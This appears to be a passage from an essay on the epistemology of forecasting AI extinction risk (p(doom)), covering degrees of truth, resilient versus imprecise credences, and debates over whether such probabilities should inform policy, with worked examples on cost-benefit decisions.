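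This objection works well against attaching one number to the sentence, but less well against Wentworth's method, in which the listener keeps track of the possible meanings. If "sphere" means a perfect sphere, the Earth isn't one. If it means something roughly round, the points on the Earth's surface needn't be equally far from the centre. The absurd conclusion follows only if the meaning of "sphere" changes during the argument.

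Another commenter proposed a simpler solution: ask the speaker to be more precise. "Every point on the Earth's surface is within 0.25% of 6,371 km from its centre" is just true. Forecasting tournaments do this when they write resolution rules. It works less well for extinction, and Sempere noted that vague outcomes like that are much easier to forecast than to define precisely. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, added that more precise words are usually somewhat vague too, and that speakers may not have started with an unambiguous idea.

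### A partial defence of degrees of truth

Demski defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction because they can resolve certain paradoxes, a reason that has little to do with everyday vagueness. The paradoxes arise because people want to discuss the truth of their beliefs in the same language in which they hold them. "This sentence is false" can't be true, because then it would be false, and can't be false, because then it would be true. If sentences can have degrees of truth, and "X is false" is as true as X is untrue, then the sentence can consistently be half true.

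Adding "half true" as a third option doesn't resolve every paradox, because "this sentence is either false or half true" then has no consistent value. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz allowed every value from 0 to 1, which, according to Demski, resolves all such paradoxes under some plausible assumptions. But degrees of truth then can't jump suddenly, so no sentence can sharply distinguish what is completely true from what is very nearly true.

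Demski thinks the same scale can capture a limited part of ordinary vagueness. People may disagree about how little hair makes a man bald, but anyone who counts Jeff as bald must also count Sid, who has less. Only the threshold changes with context.

Wentworth accepted that sentences about their own truth may need something like this, but expected the result to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes, and Demski agreed. Forecasts of extinction aren't about their own truth, so the paradoxes are no reason to distrust p(doom).

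By the time of his review, Ngo regretted starting the essay with degrees of truth, because readers thought he was mainly defending them. He now considers most formal accounts of degrees of truth pretty useless. He says his main point was that people should reason with models, and that once they do, it is hard to avoid saying that some models are closer to the truth than others.

Demski doubted this too. He sees computer programs, which consist of bits, and scientific models, which consist of equations, as collections of propositions. Ngo partly conceded. He had meant to defend using propositions to describe what is inside a model and to criticize using them to describe reality. But someone using a model also has to say things like "the real temperature is close to the temperature in my model", which is a proposition about reality. Ngo admitted the tension and suggested that he might be arguing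 for a middle position. Demski was left unsure what they still disagreed about, but thought the essay had overstated its case.

Xu suggested measuring whether a model is "closer to the truth" by how much random error a user would have to add to its predictions to make them as accurate as possible. Newton's mechanics needs almost none for a thrown ball but much more for objects moving close to the speed of light. The measure requires outcomes to compare with the predictions, so it too cannot be applied to superintelligence.

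### Whether anyone has a model of superintelligence

In a comment on Ngo's *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, Raymond Douglas said he was mostly persuaded that models matter more than propositions. He didn't think this established Ngo's conclusion that people can't be confident about superintelligence, though he allowed that the conclusion might be true for other reasons.

The conclusion needs two further premises, that nobody has a sophisticated model of superintelligence and that confidence requires one. Some people would dispute the first. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes an increasingly common view about the past 20 years, in which Yudkowsky and others did develop detailed models of the problems that smarter-than-human AI would bring. It holds that these models were at least plausible at the time, but that the behaviour of language models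 and the gradual pace of progress haven't matched them. If this view is right, the models were detailed but unreliable, and even if it is wrong, they have no record of successful predictions about superintelligence, because no such system has existed. A sophisticated model in Ngo's sense would presumably have to be well tested as well as detailed.

A long record of similar cases can also justify confidence without a model. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain most of a century before anyone worked out how, because so many patients had taken it. Ngo's conclusion still holds for superintelligence, but only because there is neither a model of it nor a long record of similar cases.

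The conclusion applies equally to people who are nearly certain that superintelligence will be safe, since they would also need a tested model or a long record of similar cases. But the conclusion doesn't determine what probability to give instead. Someone who abandons an estimate of 99.99% or 0.01% because she has no good model could still reasonably say 5% or 60%.

### Whether propositions make people overconfident

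Ngo also thinks that focusing on true-or-false propositions misleads people where good reasoning depends on building models, and that one result is unjustified confidence about superintelligence. He offers no data for this, and there appears to be no published study of whether people become more confident when they answer questions about propositions than when they reason from models.

A little anecdotal evidence suggests that the idea that strong evidence is common encourages extreme views. Yudkowsky responded to Xu's post by saying that most beliefs worth having are extreme. Another reader, who had been nervous about any odds beyond 100 to 1, wrote that the name example showed how common much larger ratios are. Neither comment shows that the post changed anyone's p(doom), and Yudkowsky held his views on AI long before it appeared.

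The best indirect evidence counts against the idea that reasoning with propositions generally makes people overconfident. Participants in the intelligence agency's forecasting tournament were well calibrated on average, although every question was about propositions. In laboratory studies, people do much worse when they give ranges for quantities, which involve no true-or-false sentence. But the tournament's questions were clearly worded, and Ngo is worried about vague ones. Rewording questions in surveys of AI researchers changes the answers a lot, which shows that answers to vague questions are unstable, but not that propositions are the cause.

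Forecasters who work from an explicit model can also be overconfident, as the first version of the model behind *AI 2027* shows. But critics can find faults in such a model more easily than in a probability given on its own, and the survey of economists showed how much disagreement a single forecast can hide. This supports part of Ngo's case.

Testing this directly wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to two groups. The first would give probabilities straight away, and the second would first describe how the relevant part of the world works and where that description might fail. Both groups would answer the same questions about AI, some vague and some precise, all resolving within a year or two. Independent judges would have to decide the vague ones. If Ngo is right, the first group's probabilities should be more extreme without being more accurate, especially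 on the vague questions. The opposite result is also possible, because people tend to find an outcome more likely once they have described it in detail.

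## Whether to state a single number

Two people can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Suppose two engineers each think a machine has a 50% chance of passing its next test. The first has never seen the machine and considers every pass rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The second has watched it take about a hundred tests and pass half of them. If the machine now passes five tests in a row, the first engineer's probability of another pass should rise to 86%, but the second's only to 52%.

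Statisticians would describe these beliefs with beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), where a and b work roughly like counts of passes and failures. The probability of a pass is a ÷ (a + b), and each pass adds one to a. The newcomer's belief goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(6, 1), which gives a probability of 6/7. The experienced engineer's goes from Beta(50, 50) to Beta(55, 50), which gives 55/105.

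The newcomer and the experienced engineer already had different beliefs before those five tests, although both would have paid up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the machine passed the first one. The newcomer should have given five passes in a row a 17% chance, and the engineer 3%.

A credence is resilient if new evidence would move it only a little. The philosopher Brian Skyrms examined this property in 1977, and *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends that forecasters report it alongside their exact estimate. For example, a forecaster could give a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year and add that she would expect five more hours of work on the question to move her estimate by six percentage points. She can't know in which direction, because if she expected to end up higher on average, she should raise her estimate now.

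A resilient forecast can still be inaccurate, since a forecast can hold steady because the forecaster has a lot of data or because she is stubborn. The 22 sceptics and concerned participants barely changed their forecasts after weeks of argument, yet the two groups stayed too far apart for both to be right. Carlsmith's estimate was less resilient, rising from 5% to more than 10% in about a year.

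### The case against using p(doom) in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a government has to justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't a justification. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies.

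A forecaster could try to justify her number with past cases, as insurers do. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for setting premiums. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

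She could also derive the number from a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids without having observed such an impact, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the relationship between size and frequency. They use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

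Without either, she can only ask people to trust her judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

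The number is this large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and roughly a thousand would be enough if all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%. A simpler check is to look at one forecaster's record. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she is probably overestimating rare events, because a calibrated forecaster would have only a 5% chance of that result.

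Given enough questions about small risks, scores can show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate them. It is harder to tell whether a good record on bank failures or epidemics will carry over to AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear link to their views on long-run risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to become forecasters. They also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of a small risk has reason to choose a number in the upper part of her range. But that number needn't be inflated, because a forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be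 0.1% or 10% should say about 5% whatever the scoring rule.

They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictive policies. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, and is not evidence that the risk is small. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that this claim is as uncertain as the forecasts they reject.

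### The case for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends giving probabilities for one-off events (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, 2024). He points out that people will express a judgement whether or not they use a number. If an expert says a Mars landing before 2050 is "unlikely", she might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might want to act differently in each case. Words can mislead even when they have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but readers tend to take it to mean 65% to 75%.

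*Communicating Uncertainty* notes that some experts avoid numbers because they feel that a number conveys more precision than they have. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars. Someone in a conversation can ask how much thought is behind a number, but a newspaper reader who sees "20%" usually can't, which is a good reason to report resilience as well.

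Numbers also make it possible to score and compare forecasts. Without them, nobody could have measured how far apart the sceptics and the concerned participants were, since both groups considered a catastrophe unlikely. Exact numbers can contain useful information too. Lewis cites research on forecasting tournaments in which everyone's Brier scores got significantly worse when researchers rounded the forecasts to seven levels. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when researchers rounded to the nearest 10%, but not to the nearest 5%. For other forecasters, rounding to the nearest 10% made no detectable difference, though Lewis suspects it caused a small loss. These forecasts came from tournaments, so they don't show that the second digit of a p(doom) contains any information.

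Another defence is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose a regulator could spend $1 billion to prevent an accident that would cost $100 billion. If she declines and cares only about expected cost, she is acting as if the chance of the accident were less than 1%.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that people treat p(doom) as rough shorthand when someone challenges it and as a serious input when they calculate what to spend. They should either leave it out of such calculations or hold it to the standards for a serious input. Alexander's main example of a useful number is Samotsvety's 17% forecast of an impeachment. An oil trader could profit from that forecast because events that the group puts at 17% happen about that often, but no such record exists for forecasts of extinction.

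Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to basing policy on estimates of AI risk. They also use numbers themselves. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called her 15% estimate optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic, which puts their own threshold near 0.015%.

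### Belief as a range

Alexander and Lewis both assume that a forecaster should have a single credence, even if she holds it lightly. Some philosophers think her credence should sometimes be imprecise, meaning a range such as 1% to 40% or, more exactly, a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

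Someone who is unsure which probability is right can take a weighted average of the candidates, but someone with an imprecise credence has no weights to use.

Evidence can be so unspecific that any exact number seems arbitrary. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why the chance that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18% or 91%.

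Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But treating ignorance as even odds gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of marbles whose colours are unknown. Dividing the possibilities into "black" and "not black" gives black a 50% chance, while dividing them into the eleven basic colour words of English gives it 1/11. Similarly, doom gets 50% if the only other possibility is survival, but 1/11 if survival is split into ten kinds.

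*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives a more practical example from the debate over pausing AI development. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early to help, or restrain only the cautious developers. After long thought, a person might be unable to say whether a pause would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, yet not think the two equally likely.

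Someone who thinks the arguments for and against a pause are exactly balanced is in a different position from someone who has no idea how to weigh them. Suppose the number of people who have signed an open letter for a pause rises from 34,000 to 40,000. That small piece of new evidence should make the first person lean toward a pause, but the second would still have no idea.

DiGiovanni considers the objection that someone who declines to give a single number would name one if forced to. He answers that a forced guess needn't be what she believes, and that intuitions about unfamiliar subjects can be systematically wrong. He also thinks the success of precise forecasts in geopolitics doesn't settle how precise forecasts about the far future should be. He concedes that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks they are less so than a single number.

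These arguments show that refusing to give a single number can be reasonable, but not that giving one is a mistake. As *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) notes, the philosopher Carr has argued that a precise credence is permissible even when the evidence is imprecise.

Elga makes the best-known objection. Suppose a person's credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets in quick succession. With Bet A she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. With Bet B she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees her $5. But Bet A is a good bet only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Her range extends past both limits, so the most natural rules for imprecise credences let her refuse both bets and forgo the $5.

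She could avoid this by always acting on the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, giving up the imprecision that was supposed to reflect her evidence. Some defenders of imprecise beliefs, such as the philosopher Isaac Levi, accept that she may refuse both bets. DiGiovanni holds that people with such beliefs can avoid these losses without acting against their preferences. For example, a person who plans for both offers at the start can see that accepting both is better than refusing both.

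Vallinder raises the separate problem that a range wide enough to represent real ignorance may never narrow. Suppose the newcomer who has never seen the machine includes every possible beta distribution in her set. Some of these would hardly change even after a million passes, so her range stays at almost 0 to 100% whatever she observes.

She could exclude the ones that evidence barely changes by fixing the sum of a and b. With a sum of 2, five passes narrow her range to between 71% and 100%, but with a sum of 100 the range is still 5% to 100%. Her observations give her no basis for choosing the sum. Vallinder concludes that defenders of imprecise credences have to let people choose their starting range largely subjectively, which removes much of the advantage over choosing a single number.

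Ranges for p(doom) have the same weakness. If someone's range is 1% to 40% and they see evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, their new range is 2% to 57%, which is wider. The odds at the top of the range are still 66 times the odds at the bottom, and this ratio stays the same after any evidence that multiplies all the odds in the range by the same factor.

### One policy under 5% and under 1% to 40%

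Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected benefit of the measure is

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion = p × $10 trillion.

For someone with a sharp credence of 5%, this is $500 billion. For someone whose range is 1% to 40%, it is anything from $100 billion to $4 trillion. DiGiovanni's starting point for such cases is a rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. The results depend on the cost:

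| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | Sharp 5% | Range of 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.5% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $300 billion | 3% | Adopt | Either |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Reject | Either |
| $5 trillion | 50% | Reject | Reject |

The range affects the decision only when the break-even risk lies inside it. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the catastrophe cost ten times more, every break-even risk would be a tenth as high, and a single estimate of 5% would justify the $1 trillion measure.

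Where maximality allows either choice, DiGiovanni suggests deciding on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences. He also mentions rules that minimise regret. Under one such rule, a government considering the $1 trillion measure compares the worst mistake it could make with each choice. Rejecting the measure would forgo a net benefit of $3 trillion if the risk is 40%, while adopting it would bring a net loss of $0.9 trillion if the risk is 1%, so the rule favours adopting it.

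In a yes-or-no choice like this one, minimising regret gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range. A person who replaces 5% with a range of 1% to 40% out of modesty may therefore act as if the risk were 20.5%, about four times the original estimate.

People with a single credence can also take its fragility into account. At a resilient 5%, the $1 trillion measure isn't worth the money. But suppose a forecaster expects a research project to show that the risk is either 32% (with a 10% chance) or 2% (with a 90% chance). Her credence is still 5%, yet she should wait for the result before deciding, if she can. If the risk turns out to be 32%, the measure will bring a net benefit of $2.2 trillion. A 10% chance of that benefit makes the project worth up to $220 billion to her.

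In practice, nobody knows how much a measure would reduce the risk either. If a measure has a 70% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 30% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected benefit at a 5% risk falls from $500 billion to $200 billion. If the chance that it helps could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, even a free measure might do more harm than good, and a more precise p(doom) wouldn't be enough to decide whether to adopt it.

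Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that a 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little idea whether an action would change that probability. They recommend making forecasts conditional on what governments and companies do. They also recommend starting with policies that are worthwhile on any plausible timeline, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

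Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The $50 billion measure nearly meets this standard, since it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%. But this approach can't settle whether to adopt expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high, such as a long pause. Sarma and colleagues also warn that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

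The online discussion about the word "overconfident" included the claim that lowering everyone's confidence would change few decisions about safety. This holds for people who are nearly certain of doom, since someone who lowers her probability of doom from 99.99% to 90% will still support every measure in the table. But someone who raises hers from 0.01% to 1% will now support the $50 billion measure, which she would previously have rejected. With these costs, reducing overconfidence matters more among people who are nearly certain of safety.

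Stated probabilities may have little effect on decisions. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. One commentator found this hard to reconcile with how little alarm the field showed. Another replied that many researchers will give numbers in a survey that don't reflect any settled belief. If so, making the numbers less extreme would change little, because few people act on them.

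### How to report an uncertain forecast

No published trial appears to have tested whether some ways of reporting p(doom) lead officials to better decisions than others, so the evidence for any of them is indirect. Research on whether experts gain trust by being open about uncertainty has produced mixed results.

The simplest change is to report a range. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends one that separates ignorance from chance. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. CSET would also have her report a lower bound, called Belief, of 1/6, because she has seen one star, and an upper bound, called Plausibility, of 4/6, because she has seen two blank sides. For AI risk, policymakers would ask an expert how certain she is that a catastrophe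 will happen and, separately, how certain she is that it won't. If she answers 2% and 60%, her range is 2% to 40% (100% minus 60%).

Ranges can be overconfident too, and the ones Carlini's readers gave were. For a risk that may take decades to resolve, nobody can check whether a range of 2% to 40% is wide enough.

A forecaster who publishes results from several models lets readers see which assumptions matter. Kokotajlo's comparison of growth curves let readers see which assumptions affected his date for automated coding, and it was more informative than an unexplained wide range would have been. Comparing models works only if they differ in the assumptions that are in doubt.

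Forecasters can also state in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. Adding a size, such as "this would move me from 5% to 15%", would let others check whether the forecaster did move. Lewis's statements of resilience can be checked too. Someone who expects five more hours of work to move her estimate by six points can do the work and see how far it moves. Repeating this would show whether she underestimates how much she has left to learn, but not whether her final number was right.

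Finally, forecasters can report separately what their own model or reasoning implies and what they believe after weighing other people's opinions. Lifland and Jurkovic did something similar with their timelines model. Suppose one forecaster's reasoning gives a 30% risk and another's gives 2%, and after discussion both say 16%. A newcomer who hears only the final figures will see two forecasters agree, and may become more confident for no good reason.

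Because nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, now that its medians are public, forecasters in future tournaments could start from them and make only small adjustments. Their estimates would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.
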